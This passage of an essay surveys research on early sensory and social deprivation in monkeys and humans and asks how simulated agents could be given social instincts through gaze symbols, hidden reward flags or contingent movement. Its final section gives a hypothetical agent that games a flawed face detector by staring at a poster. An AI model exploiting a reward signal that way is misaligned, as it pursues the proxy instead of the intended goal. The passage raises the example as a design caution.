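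A normal macaque develops face patches, areas of the temporal lobe that respond more to faces than to other objects. Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017), in *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, scanned four infants repeatedly and found that the patches became stable at about 200 days, mostly because these areas gradually stopped responding to other things. In the monkeys raised without seeing faces, the face patches were weak, inconsistent or absent. Patches for hands, bodies and scenes, which these monkeys had seen, still formed in their usual places, and the hand patches were slightly larger than normal.

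Their behaviour changed too. In photographs that included both faces and hands, all four normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces. All three deprived monkeys, for whom gloved hands had been the interesting things in the room, looked more at the hands. Arcaro and colleagues conclude that monkeys learn to look at faces because faces matter in their daily lives.

Seeing faces later helped only partly. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) reports that the face regions never became as strong as in normally raised animals. In *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning*, Sharma and Livingstone (2025) tested three face-deprived monkeys two, three or five years after they had begun to see faces. The one with five years' experience had lost its bias towards hands, while the other two had kept it. In all three, neurons that would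 normally prefer faces responded to a mixture of faces and hands. The researchers also showed the faces of 18 monkeys with a threatening or a neutral expression. They could work out both whose face it was and which expression it had from the neurons of normal monkeys, but neither from those of the deprived monkeys. Another abstract by Sharma and co-workers emphasises the recovery more, reporting that such monkeys do acquire an interest in faces and some face selectivity, but it describes the same lasting faults in fine detail.

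The 2017 paper's most relevant result for a test world is that all three monkeys joined groups of juveniles after the deprivation ended and integrated normally. If so, a year without faces damaged their ability to read faces but left their interest in company largely intact. The paper reports this result in one sentence and gives no measurements of how the monkeys behaved in those groups, so subtler problems could have gone unnoticed. The earlier experiment with mutual gaze and lip-smacking suggests that faces may still add something to social motivation.

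### Monkeys that preferred faces anyway

A similar experiment nine years earlier had seemed to show the opposite. In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. Before they had seen a real face, the monkeys preferred photographs of human and monkey faces and could tell individual faces apart.

Arcaro and colleagues dispute this reading. They point out that the deprived monkeys looked at faces more than at objects on average, but the difference was statistically significant only in the normally raised monkeys. The same was true of telling faces apart. This weakens Sugita's case but doesn't show that the preference was absent, because a real but modest preference can easily miss significance in a small group of animals.

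The two sets of results also conflict less than the titles suggest, because the experiments tested different preferences. Sugita's monkeys chose between faces and objects. The main looking test in the later study compared faces with hands, which these monkeys had known all their lives from feeding and play. A weak innate preference for faces could be enough to favour them over objects but not over familiar hands. The brain scans don't rule out such a preference, because it could depend on a detector outside the face patches. *Face detection mechanisms* adds that a scanner might miss face-selective neurons if they are scattered rather than clustered.

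Age may matter as well. Arcaro and colleagues wanted to avoid early exposure to faces, so they waited until the deprived monkeys were 90 days old before showing them any. An inborn preference could have faded by then, as it seems to in human babies. *Face processing in animal models* describes three-week-old macaques, also raised without faces, that already appeared to have a coarse idea of a face. Age can't explain Sugita's result, though, since his monkeys were at least six months old.

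Arcaro and colleagues reply that a predisposition that disappears without experience is weak and hard to distinguish from learning. That is a fair point about monkeys, but the difference matters a great deal to someone programming a simulation. The programmer has to write a detector that guides the first few weeks, even a weak one, but can leave a learned preference to develop through experience.

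After raising monkeys without letting them see faces, Sugita showed them either human or monkey faces for a month. They soon became good at telling apart faces of the kind they had seen, but had marked difficulty with the other kind. An agent that first sees crude faces might likewise become good at telling apart only crude faces.

### Cataracts removed after a few months

Some babies are born with cataracts so dense that they see only light and dark. Surgeons usually remove the clouded lenses within months, and the babies then see through contact lenses. These children miss all patterned vision for a short time, whereas the monkeys raised by masked carers missed only faces, but for much longer.

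Gao, Maurer and Nishimura (2013), in *Altered representation of facial expressions after early visual deprivation*, tested ten adults who had no patterned vision for roughly the first two to ten months of life. In earlier research, people from the same group had matched strong expressions across different faces as accurately as other people. In this subtler task, participants saw 171 pairs of pictures of one woman, showing six emotions at three strengths plus a neutral face, and rated how similar the feelings in each pair were on a seven-point scale.

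The researchers then used multidimensional scaling, a method that maps the pictures so that those people rate as similar lie close together. The axes suggest which qualities people used to judge similarity. Adults with normal vision seemed to use four: how pleasant the feeling was, how aroused the person was, how powerful the person felt, and how intense the expression was. The cataract group's ratings gave clear axes for pleasantness and power, and probably one for intensity. No axis corresponded to arousal, which typically developing children already use at age two. The cataract group also placed neutral faces with the negative ones, as seven-year-olds do.

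Poor eyesight at the time of testing probably wasn't the cause. Ten people with normal vision rated blurred pictures that jittered from side to side, and their results resembled those of the first comparison group. But the sample was small, all the pictures showed one woman, and naming the axes involves some judgement. Gao and colleagues say they can't explain why arousal in particular is missing.

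These adults could still read *V*, whether the other person feels good or bad, which is the part that matters most in the compassion/spite circuit. They may have lost a sense of how worked up the other person is. An agent with the same gap would respond to misery and contentment in the right direction but might treat a panicking companion much like a gloomy one.

More recent brain scans fit this picture of limited damage. *Impact of a transient neonatal visual deprivation* (Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 adults treated for cataracts with 16 others as they looked at faces, bodies, houses, tools and words. In the cataract group, the first visual area of the cortex represented simple visual detail less well, but the later areas that sort images into categories worked normally. When people with ordinary vision saw blurred pictures, both stages worked less well, so the cataract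 group's later areas had apparently adapted to poor input. An artificial neural network trained on degraded images showed the same pattern of impaired early stages and resilient later ones.

Not every skill recovers. Mattioni and colleagues list earlier studies in which people treated for cataracts had trouble remembering faces, noticing the spacing of the features, and automatically following another person's gaze, though they could usually detect a face and recognise an emotion. Maurer (2017), in *Critical Periods Reexamined*, concludes from decades of such research that deprivation can do damage during several periods, and that the age at which a skill normally appears doesn't predict when those periods occur. For example, sensitivity to the spacing of features isn't mature until adolescence, yet losing the first few months of vision impairs it permanently.

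Much longer blindness has different effects. Five people who gained sight late in childhood couldn't tell faces from other patterns at first but improved markedly within months. *A Lack of Experience-Dependent Plasticity* describes M. M., who lost his sight at 3 and regained it in one eye at 46. More than ten years later he still had trouble with faces, even though he had seen them for his first three years. His case suggests that rendering faces only during a short nursery phase of a simulation may not be enough. However, M. M. also had trouble with objects and three-dimensional shapes, and his difficulty with faces may stem from that.

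When people have trouble reading eyes, they use other cues to tell what someone is attending to. According to *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following*, newly sighted children rely on the turn of a person's head and the direction of the voice. They reach joint attention (two people attending to one thing, each aware that the other is) without reading the eyes.

### Born blind, born deaf, or unable to smile

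Selma Fraiberg, a psychoanalyst who followed blind infants at home in the 1960s and 1970s, found that they smiled at their mothers' voices, but less reliably than sighted babies smile at a face. Bouncing and tickling worked better than voices at making them smile. Parents often mistook a baby's quiet face for lack of interest until Fraiberg pointed out that the baby showed what it wanted by reaching and searching with its hands.

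Later development is often slower in children born blind. In the 1990s, Peter Hobson and colleagues found that a substantial minority of young children born blind showed features of autism. Hobson and Tony Lee (2010) traced nine blind children who had met the criteria for autism about eight years earlier. Most no longer met them, while sighted autistic children in a comparison group still did. Hobson's explanation is that sighted babies can see another person's attitude to something they are both looking at, while blind children have to learn it by other means, mainly language. If he is right, lacking sight delays social development but doesn't permanently prevent it.

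The brain regions involved can develop through other senses. In *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity*, people born blind explored 3D-printed faces with their hands in a scanner, and part of the fusiform gyrus, where sighted people have a face area, responded selectively to the faces. These participants knew faces by touch and had spent their lives among people, whereas the macaques had only ever touched masks, which may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other.

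Deafness allows a cleaner comparison, because the same loss occurs in very different homes. Brenda Schick and colleagues (2007) tested whether 176 deaf children understood that another person can hold a false belief. Deaf children of deaf parents, who had used sign language from birth, did as well as hearing children of the same age. Deaf children of hearing parents lagged behind, and most of these children had first encountered a full language late. They were held back by the lack of a partner who could talk to them in a form they could perceive, not by the missing sound, since both groups were deaf.

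The melody of baby talk has a counterpart in sign language. Nobuo Masataka found in the 1990s that deaf mothers sign more slowly and with larger movements to their babies than to adults. Six-month-olds prefer this style of signing, including hearing babies who have never seen a signed language. The hearing babies may have carried over a liking for slow, exaggerated speech. If not, part of the preference that researchers have studied in voices isn't specific to hearing.

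People with Möbius syndrome are born with weak or paralysed facial muscles, and many can't move their eyes sideways. They see other people's expressions but can't make their own. Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto (2010) tested 37 adults with the syndrome and found that they recognised expressions as well as 37 matched adults did. In Byrnes's account, Sam learns what a smile means partly by noticing that he smiles when he is pleased. People who have never smiled must be able to learn this another way, perhaps by seeing others smile in situations they enjoy themselves. An agent may therefore not need a movable face to understand one, as long as it shares situations with agents that have them.

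Bogart and colleagues also found in 2012 that people born with facial paralysis put more expression into their voices, words and gestures than people who acquired it later. Other people still tend to judge them as less happy than they are. Their social motives are intact, and the difficulty arises because others look for the feeling in their faces instead of their voices, words and gestures.

Sighted babies of blind parents are perhaps the nearest human equivalent of removing gaze alone. Their parents talk to them and hold them but don't return their gaze. Senju, Vernetti and colleagues (2015), in *Early Social Experience Affects the Development of Eye Gaze Processing*, followed 14 such infants from 6–10 months to 12–16 months. Their social skills were typical overall, but they paid less attention to adults' eye movements than other infants did, and the gap widened with age. They also met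 sighted adults, so gaze was scarce rather than absent.

Infant macaques raised by humans in a nursery looked longer at faces whose eyes were directed at them, as mother-raised infants did. But only the mother-raised infants became more attentive to such faces as they grew. The inborn preference for direct gaze seems to need a partner who makes eye contact rewarding in order to grow stronger.

### When almost everything is missing

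The best-known deprivation experiments are much less specific. In the 1950s Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, separated newborn rhesus monkeys from their mothers and gave each of them two artificial ones, one made of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. Some monkeys got their milk from the wire mother and others from the cloth one. Both groups spent most of their time clinging to the cloth mother, so contact was evidently rewarding in itself.

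One infant was born before Harlow's team had finished its surrogate's face, so it spent about six months with a cloth mother whose head was a blank wooden ball. When it later received cloth mothers with painted faces, it turned their heads around until it saw only the smooth backs, and did so again whenever the experimenters turned them forward. This is a single animal, but much like the macaques that preferred hands, it preferred what it had grown up with to something that looked more like a monkey.

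Monkeys raised with only soft cloth mothers often rocked back and forth, mated badly and neglected or attacked their first infants. William Mason and Gershon Berkson (1975) found that a surrogate that moved about the cage largely prevented the rocking. Harlow also raised monkeys in total isolation. Most recovered after three months alone, but six or twelve months left them terrified of others and unable to play. In the early 1970s, however, Harlow and Stephen Suomi put monkeys isolated for six months together with normal three-month-old monkeys, which clung to them instead of attacking. After about half a year, the isolated monkeys' behaviour was close to normal.

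An isolated monkey lacks faces, voices, warmth, play and any partner that reacts to what it does, so its troubles can't show which of these it needed. Gene Sackett (1966), also at Wisconsin, came closer to isolating one channel by raising monkeys alone for nine months and showing them slides. Between about 80 and 120 days of age, pictures of a threatening monkey disturbed them much more than other pictures did, though no monkey had ever threatened them. The reaction then faded. Byrnes doubts that a particular expression can trigger an innate fear. This is some of the best evidence that it can, although the slides also showed the animal's posture. The learning rule in Byrnes's model would predict the fading if nothing ever follows the threat.

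*Maternal care predicts facial expression processing in macaques* (O'Callaghan, 2025) cites research in which isolated monkeys responded abnormally to facial expressions. In the paper's own experiments, macaques whose mothers had groomed and cradled them more as infants were better at distinguishing expressions. These mothers may also have spent more time face to face with their infants, so touch may not be the cause.

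For human children, the strongest evidence comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project. In the early 2000s, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox, Charles Zeanah and colleagues assessed 136 children aged 6 to 31 months in Romanian institutions. They randomly assigned half to foster families funded by the project and the rest to usual care. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups are very likely due to the foster care. At three and a half, about half the foster children were securely attached to a caregiver, compared with fewer than one in five of the usual-care group. At four and a half, the foster children's average IQ was 81, compared with 73 in the usual-care group and 109 among children who had always lived with their families.

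Unlike an agent in a gridworld, the children in the institutions saw faces and heard voices all day, but they rarely had one adult who knew them and responded to them, because each carer had many children and the shifts kept changing. Brain recordings by Margaret Moulson and colleagues (2009) support this reading. The institutionalised children had smaller and slower electrical responses to faces in general, but their responses to fearful and happy faces differed in a similar way to those of children in families. However, Gao and colleagues cite a study in which children who had spent their early lives in Romanian orphanages were less accurate at identifying expressions.

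The children were also far more likely than family-raised children to walk out the door with a stranger, and foster care only partly reduced this. A visitor might mistake such a child's lack of wariness for unusual friendliness. An agent in Byrnes's stranger exercise whose fear never switches on would look friendly for the same reason.

### Lost skill, lost motive, or another route

These cases fall into three groups, and each suggests a different result for an agent raised without a channel.

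| What the loss affects | Cases | Prediction for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual skill | Face-deprived macaques; adults treated for cataracts | Seeks company, but misreads the signal when it first appears |
| Social motivation | Isolated monkeys; to some degree, institutionalised children | Stays indifferent, fearful or indiscriminate even when it can read others |
| Nothing lasting, because another channel takes over | Deaf children with signing parents; most people with Möbius syndrome | Behaves like an agent raised with the channel, perhaps after a delay |

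In a simulation, an experimenter can separate the first two outcomes with a test that is impossible in a monkey. After training, the program could feed the other agent's true feelings directly into the learner's reward function, bypassing its eyes. If the learner then starts to help, it had the motive but lacked the skill to read those feelings. If it still does nothing, the problem lies somewhere after perception.

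Whether another channel can take over depends on how many are left. Suppose each channel independently has a 60% chance of detecting another agent in each encounter. The table shows the chance that the conspecific flag turns on if one cue is enough and if the circuit needs at least two.

| Channels in the world | One cue is enough | Two cues needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 82% |
| 3 | 94% | 65% |
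| 2 | 84% | 36% |
| 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

With these invented numbers, a blind or deaf child is in the second row and loses little, especially if one cue is enough. A typical gridworld is in the last row. The reassuring cases therefore don't show that a world with no channels would be adequate. The closest natural comparison for that world is Harlow's isolation chamber. The reassuring cases do suggest that a programmer who has included two or three channels can leave out another without much harm, as long as the remaining ones also convey what the other agent feels and whether it is paying attention.

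People also adapt to a child's missing sense. Deaf parents sign, and the parents of the blind babies Fraiberg studied learned to watch the babies' hands. Simulated partners will adapt only if they can learn too. A blind agent whose partners communicate only by facial expression would be far worse off than a blind child.

### Does software have critical periods?

The macaques never fully made up for their first year, but an agent using the simplest version of Byrnes's predictor could largely make up for early training without faces, because that predictor has no critical period. In the earlier illustration, the agent's prediction had fallen to 0.003 after 50 encounters without faces. If the detector then starts to fire, with the learning rate still at 0.1, the prediction is back at 0.88 after 20 encounters, not far below that of an agent that had seen faces from the start. A lasting gap appears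 only if the learning rate falls with age, as it does by design in the gosling sketch.

Sensitive periods in the brain also end for other reasons. Face patches form partly by losing responses to other things, and cortex that one kind of input doesn't use may come to serve another. *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 1*, a set of conference abstracts from 2026, reports that the visual cortex of blind people works more closely than usual with a network involved in control and decisions. Maurer suggests that other senses taking over unused cortex may explain some of the stranger results in cataract patients. A programmer, by contrast, can give a program more memory or leave part of its network untouched until the new signal arrives.

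Artificial networks trained without faces do better than the macaques did. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every picture containing a face from the training set of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Units that preferred faces still formed, though they responded less exclusively to faces, rather like the macaques' neurons. The network was not significantly worse at categorising faces or telling them apart. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* reports that models predicting the activity of human face and body areas also kept their preferences after training without faces or bodies. These models were trained on brain activity from people who had seen faces all their lives, so they are weaker evidence of what a system could learn without that experience.

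Early deprivation can also do lasting harm to software. Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto (2019) imitated a cataract by blurring the pictures in the early part of an image network's training. If the blur lasted too long, the network never caught up, however long it trained on sharp pictures afterwards. Turning the pictures upside down at the same stage did no lasting harm. The harm seems to depend on whether the basic texture of the input changes. A world without faces but with normal edges and shading may be more like the upside-down pictures, while a change from coloured tiles to rendered bodies would be more like the switch from blurred to sharp pictures.

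Agents that learn by trial and error have a further problem, because their habits determine what they see. The macaques that preferred hands kept looking at hands when faces were available, and so got less practice with faces. Similarly, if an agent learns in a world without faces that other agents' heads contain nothing useful, it may never look at one long enough to find out that this has changed. Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues (2022) found that reinforcement learning agents tend to rely too much on their earliest experiences, and that periodically resetting part of the network helps.

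A programmer can also measure the effect of delaying faces directly, by saving copies of an agent at several points in a run without faces, then adding faces and giving every copy the same further training. If the copy that first sees a face after 900,000 steps ends up as sociable as the one that first sees a face after 1,000, most of the run can take place without faces, which takes less computation.

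## Can simple symbols in a gridworld stand in for gaze and expression?

Leaving faces out of most of a run saves computation, and leaving them out altogether would save more. An animal's face detector has to start from light falling on the retina, but a detector in a program can read a number instead. A designer could therefore include "is looking at me" as a value in the agent's observation, without rendering any eyes.

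There is a good argument for using symbols in place of gaze and expression. A detector may take in a whole image but pass on very little, perhaps a single on-or-off signal. If *x* is the image, *d* the detector and *f* the rest of the instinct, the social reward is *f*(*d*(*x*)). A symbol *s* that always equals *d*(*x*) gives the same reward, *f*(*s*). Rendering a face just to reduce it to one bit therefore seems like wasted work. It also adds a way to fail, since an agent with a sound instinct but poor vision would seem unsociable.

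The argument holds only if the symbol comes on whenever the detector would have, including when the detector would have been wrong. The learner also has to perceive something that correlates with the symbol, or it can't learn what the symbol is about.

### Three ways to replace a glance

Suppose Sam and Zoe are now agents in a grid, and the designer needs a substitute for Zoe's glance at Sam. The designer could put a number in Zoe's cell that gives the direction of her gaze. Sam's network receives this number with its other inputs and has to learn what it means. Alternatively, the program could check whether Zoe is attending to Sam and send the result only to his reward function. The designer could also add no signal and make Zoe respond to what Sam does, so that her attention shows in the timing of her movements.

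| Substitute | What Sam's learning network receives | What his reward circuit receives |
|---|---|---|
| A symbol to interpret | A number for the direction of Zoe's gaze | The same number, if the designer connects it |
| A hidden flag | Nothing new | 1 when Zoe attends to Sam, otherwise 0 |
| Contingency alone | Zoe's movements, which depend on his | Whatever a detector can extract from their timing |

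An animal's eyes send signals to both its innate detectors and its cortex, so the closest match in a gridworld is a visible symbol that both the learner and the reward circuit receive.

### How little do people need?

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened and closed. They asked the students to write down what happened. Only one gave an almost purely geometrical description, and most of the others wrote about people who fought, chased and hid. The students inferred from movement alone that somebody was there and roughly what that somebody felt. These are *C* and *V* in the compassion/spite formula.

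But the students had lived among people with faces for about twenty years. In Byrnes's account, an adult's predictors respond to many things that would never set off the innate detector, such as the word "spider". The film shows how widely a trained response can generalize, but leaves open whether triangles could have trained it.

Infants have had less practice. Susan Johnson, Virginia Slaughter and Susan Carey (1998) showed 12-month-olds an unfamiliar furry object. For some infants it had a face, and for some it responded to their sounds and movements with beeps and flashing lights. When the object turned to one side, infants tended to look the same way if it had a face or had responded to them, but not if it lacked both features. Fani Deligianni and colleagues (2011) found something similar in eight-month-olds, using a faceless object on a screen that moved when the infant looked at it.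 This is good evidence that contingent responses can partly substitute for eyes, and it fits the proposal that babies look at faces partly because faces respond to them. However, eight-month-olds have already had many responsive faces to learn from.

The helper-hinderer studies suggested that simple shapes could prompt something like moral preference in infants, but the effect may have relied on gaze. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom (2007) let infants watch a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill while one shape pushed it up and another pushed it down. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Hamlin reported in 2015 that this preference depended on the climber's eyes pointing towards the top of the hill.

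A much larger replication found no reliable preference for the helper. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues (2025) tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old across 37 laboratories, and could include 567 of them in the analysis. In the social version, 49% chose the helper. When the shapes pushed a lifeless object instead, 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The preference may appear at a later age or need a different display, but the original result doesn't justify building a world out of coloured shapes.

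### Gaze as a number

*The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of small gridworld tasks modelled on experiments with children. The agent sees the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it and earns a reward for eating an apple. A scripted peer knows how to reach the apple. The agent sees this peer as a short list of integers, including one for the direction of the peer's gaze and one for the direction in which the peer is pointing. The two count as making eye contact when they are in the same row or column and face each other.

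In the pointing task, the room contains two objects of the same kind, such as two boxes or two levers. The peer points to the one that gives access to the apple. If the agent uses the other one, it can't get the apple for the rest of the episode. Agents practised with five kinds of object. They also practised opening a single door with no peer present, so that they would know how doors work. The researchers then tested them in a room with two doors and a pointing peer. The agents succeeded in 95.2% of the training tasks but only 45.2% of the tests, which is about what guessing would give. When the peer named a colour instead of pointing, they succeeded in 95.9% of the training tasks but again failed with doors.

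So the agents had learned something like "when the integer is 3, open the box on that side", which didn't extend to doors. Fourteen-month-olds can follow a point to a hidden toy, but they have a year of experience that the agents lacked. A drawn arm might have helped, because a line from a hand to a door looks much like a line from a hand to a box, whereas the integer 3 doesn't look like pointing. Kovač and colleagues did not compare a drawn arm with the integer, so this is a guess.

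Another task is closer to how people use gaze. The peer names one of the two colours at random before the agent makes eye contact, and the correct one afterwards. The agent should ignore the first message and trust the second, much as a person ignores a remark meant for someone else. Here the agents did not master even the training tasks. Kovač and colleagues suspect that the random messages were too misleading, since half of them happened to be right.

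The agents made some use of gaze in a task adapted from chimpanzee research, in which an apple counted only if the peer wasn't watching. They did better than agents that couldn't see the peer, but worse than agents with no peer in the room. The second comparison is a little unfair, because an agent that is alone never has to wait for anyone to look away.

None of these agents had a social instinct. They learned about gaze because it led to apples, and in a test of imitation some ignored the peer and learned to use the objects by trial and error. An innate detector would avoid part of the problem. If the programmer connects the gaze integer to the conspecific flag, the flag turns on in a room with doors as well as in a room with boxes. The short-term predictors and the agent's choice of action would still have to generalise, or the agent might have the right reaction in every room but be able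 to act on it only in familiar ones.

### A reward for something the agent can't see

Lee, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning*, used a form of hidden flag. Each of their agents has a network that spreads its attention over the grid, giving every cell a weight. The program compares the agents' maps at each step and pays them for attending to the same things:

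*R* = *R*(task) − β × *D*

*D* measures how much the maps differ, and β sets how much this matters. Suppose one agent puts 80% of its attention on a deer and 10% on each of two berries, while the other puts 80% on the first berry and 10% on each of the other two items. *D* is then 0.31, on a scale from 0 for identical maps to 0.69 for maps that don't overlap.

In the deer-hunting task, an agent earns 1 point for picking a berry. Two agents earn 5 points each for a deer, but only if one stands beside it while the other catches it. Agents with the extra reward learned to catch the deer, while those without it only gathered berries. The reward also helped agents meet at a common landmark and helped beginners learn faster alongside an expert. In a game where agents had to collect the same colour of coin as their partners, agents with the reward did no better than the same network without it,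 apparently because going for the nearest coin worked well enough.

This mechanism is useful as engineering but odd as a model of an instinct, because nothing in the grid shows where a partner's attention is. The program reads it directly from the partner's network, which no brain can do. Lee and colleagues say that their mechanism is not equivalent to human joint attention, and it does lack each partner's knowledge that the other is attending too. They also mention an earlier gridworld system by Kobayashi and colleagues (2012) that used a fixed formula to calculate a degree of "eye contact" between agents, a measure very close to the "is looking at me" flag.

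A hidden flag is a particular problem for Byrnes's circuit because its predictors use only the agent's perceptions and thoughts. Suppose Zoe attends to Sam in 30% of their encounters and her cell looks the same either way. Under the learning rule, the prediction *p* stays around 0.3 whether or not she is attending. If her cell also contains a gaze number, *p* can rise towards 1 when she looks at Sam and fall towards 0 when she doesn't. With the flag alone, Sam could still learn which of his actions tend to bring the reward, but he couldn't learn to recognise her attention, which in Byrnes's account is how people come to want approval.

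This shortcut is a bigger problem for expression than for gaze. A designer could send Zoe's true mood to Sam's reward function as *V*. The circuit would multiply four correct numbers and produce a correct reward, but the experiment would skip the transient empathetic simulation, which gives Sam a sense of her mood. Doing this occasionally is a useful check on motive, but if every run does it, the experiments never test how the agent gets from a sign of distress to a feeling about it.

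### Finding a partner by touch

The third substitute needs no symbol, and people can use it with almost no information. *Joint Perception of a Shared Object* describes the standard experiment, called perceptual crossing. Two people in separate rooms each use a mouse to move along an invisible line. Each feels a touch on the hand when their position coincides with the other person, a fixed object, or a lure that copies the other person's movements at a constant distance. All three feel the same. The participants click when they think they have met the other person.

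Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart (2009) found that about 66% of clicks came after contact with the other person, 23% after the lure and 11% after the fixed object. But a single touch from the lure was about as likely to produce a click as a touch from the person. More clicks followed contact with the person because participants met each other much more often than they met the lure. When two people cross, both feel it and turn back, so they keep crossing. Someone who crosses the lure turns back alone, because the other person has felt nothing and moves on.

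This kind of contingency therefore depends on both partners searching for each other. *The Feeling Is Mutual* reports that, among ten pairs, a clearer sense of the other's presence was associated with both players recognising each other, rather than with one player being right. This signal won't arise in a gridworld where the only learning agent is paired with a scripted partner that never searches for it.

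People can also mistake a recording for a live partner. In the first study of *A Minimal Turing Test*, participants could tell a human partner from a machine that moved back and forth regularly, but they judged both live and recorded human movement to be a person. They may have been relying on irregular movement instead of on whether their partner responded to them. Babies who lose interest when a live video of someone becomes a recording seem to distinguish the two better, perhaps because a face and voice give them more to compare with their own actions. *A Sensorimotor Signature of the Transition to Conscious Social Perception* notes that those video experiments inspired perceptual crossing.

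Small artificial networks can do the task too. Severino, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Social contingency in embodied neural networks relies on co-constructed dynamical mechanisms*, trained populations of networks with simple simulated bodies and picked out 111 that performed reliably under varied conditions. These networks used four different strategies and switched between them depending on what had happened so far and what the partner was doing. All 111 shared one mechanism. The sensor switched on and off in a pattern that only a responsive partner produced, and the network could settle into a stable interaction only while that pattern continued, so interactions with a fixed object broke down.

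That comes close to specifying how to build an innate detector. A programmer could connect such a circuit to the conspecific flag and get a signal that turns on for a responsive partner and off for a rock, without using faces or labels. Severino and colleagues trained their networks on the task, so the result doesn't show that any animal is born with this mechanism. The signal also indicates only that somebody is there and responding. That covers *C* and much of what eye contact does, but a frightened partner and a contented one could produce the same pattern.

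### What agents learn from movement

In principle, movement can convey more than that, as it did in Heider and Simmel's film. *ThreeDWorld* (Gan, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulator that can give agents physical bodies, and describes an experiment on which moving things an untrained agent finds worth watching. The agent observed a room containing lifeless objects and several robots that behaved in different ways, for example by chasing and hiding or by imitating movements. The designers removed surface details that might have shown which robots were interesting. The agent's only motive was curiosity, meaning that it looked wherever it expected its predictions to improve most.

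The observer came to divide its attention among the robots much as human adults did when watching the same scene through a virtual reality headset, although nobody had programmed it to treat animate things as important. This supports the idea that an agent can learn to notice others without innate detectors for them. But it is little evidence about motives, because a curious agent should lose interest in a partner once it can predict that partner perfectly, whereas people grow attached to friends whose habits they know well.

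A gridworld agent can also benefit from company without any social feeling. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) placed learners in a ten-by-ten maze with four reward sites, with an expert present for the first ten episodes and absent for the next ten. Some learners tended to move towards the expert. Others raised the value of whatever move they saw the expert make in a given cell. None inferred the expert's goals or knowledge, yet during the first ten episodes all of them collected more reward than the best solitary learner.

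The learners that stayed near the expert might have seemed to want company, and the differences between them appeared only after the expert left. Followers that had built an internal map of the maze kept improving and ended up ahead of the learners that had copied moves. Followers without a map did worse than solitary learners of the same type, because they had come to rely on the expert. Swapping two of the rewards produced a similar collapse. An experimenter who finds that agents with a coded instinct do well in groups should compare them with plain followers like Keßler and colleagues' before crediting the instinct.

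### From a text game to the Matrix

The programmer Jacob Cannell makes the broadest case for simple worlds in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). A simbox ("simulation sandbox") is a closed world for testing whether an AI design produces agents that are both intelligent and altruistic. The agents grow up without knowing that their world is simulated, and human judges rate how they treat one another. Cannell thinks a useful simbox could be as simple as a text game run by a language model, in which agents act and speak by typing commands. Later versions might resemble Minecraft, and the most advanced might resemble the world of *The Matrix*, with magic in place of technology. He argues that the exact physics matters little, because intelligent agents learn whatever physics their world has.

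Cannell's remark in the essay that high fidelity is "probably not that important" is about values, though a reader could easily take it as advice about graphics. Cannell means that an AI need not match people's specific goals closely if it aims to increase their ability to pursue whatever goals they have.

His account of the brain is less favourable to text games when it comes to signals. Like Byrnes, he thinks crude innate circuits, such as a newborn's face detector, help the brain find the right learned concepts. He adds that empathy draws on facial expression, pupil size, blinking and tone of voice. In his view, this matching has to happen during a limited period, and it fails if early experience differs too much from what evolution prepared the animal for. A text game would differ greatly from the experience a child's instincts evolved for.

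Cannell avoids the problem by not copying the human detectors, which he thinks would be rather complex to do. He would let a first set of agents grow up in a suitable simulated world, use debugging tools to find the part of their networks that represents what others want, and build a trimmed copy of it into later agents. A detector made this way would be suited to whatever its world displays, including text. A simple world is therefore reasonable for his project, which needs agents that care about others by any workable mechanism. But this approach can't test whether a particular human circuit works, because it would replace the part being tested.

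Success in a text game is also harder to attribute to a social instinct. "Zoe looks at you and frowns" is a symbol to interpret, and a language model has been trained on many such sentences in human writing. Kovač and colleagues turned some of their tasks into text and gave language models a few worked examples. GPT-4 chose the right box in 75% of 20 rooms, and in 55% when the examples with a peer had involved other objects. Far stronger models have appeared since 2023 and would probably do better. But if one of them comforted Zoe, its training on human writing would explain that at least as well as any instinct in its reward function.

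### A flag that is never wrong

A hand-written flag is most useful for finding faults in a circuit. If an agent receives perfect information about who is attending to it and how they feel, and still treats them badly, more realistic faces won't fix the circuit. A success is weaker evidence, because the flag, like the "4" that marks an agent's cell, produces no misses or false alarms.

The simplest way to make a flag more realistic is to add random errors. If a partner attends to the agent 20% of the time and the program flips the flag in 10% of steps, the flag is correctly on in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of steps and falsely on in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%, so nearly a third of the signals are false. This makes learning slower and noisier, but the false signals occur equally often wherever the agent goes, so the agent gains nothing by looking for them.

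A detector that reads images makes systematic errors, and an agent can learn what triggers them. Suppose a companion glances at the agent once every ten steps, and the agent receives a reward of 1 each time the detector registers a glance. The same world contains a poster of a smiling face, which sets off the detector in half of the steps the agent spends in front of it. Over 100 steps, the agent can earn 10 from the companion or 50 from the poster, so an agent that maximises reward will choose the poster.

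People enjoy portraits and television, but few replace their friends with them, so something in the human system must limit how well images substitute for company. It might be boredom, or the lack of any response. A circuit without this limit would pass every test in a world where the flag comes on only for a real glance, and an engineer would discover the fault only after moving the agent to a world that contains images of people.

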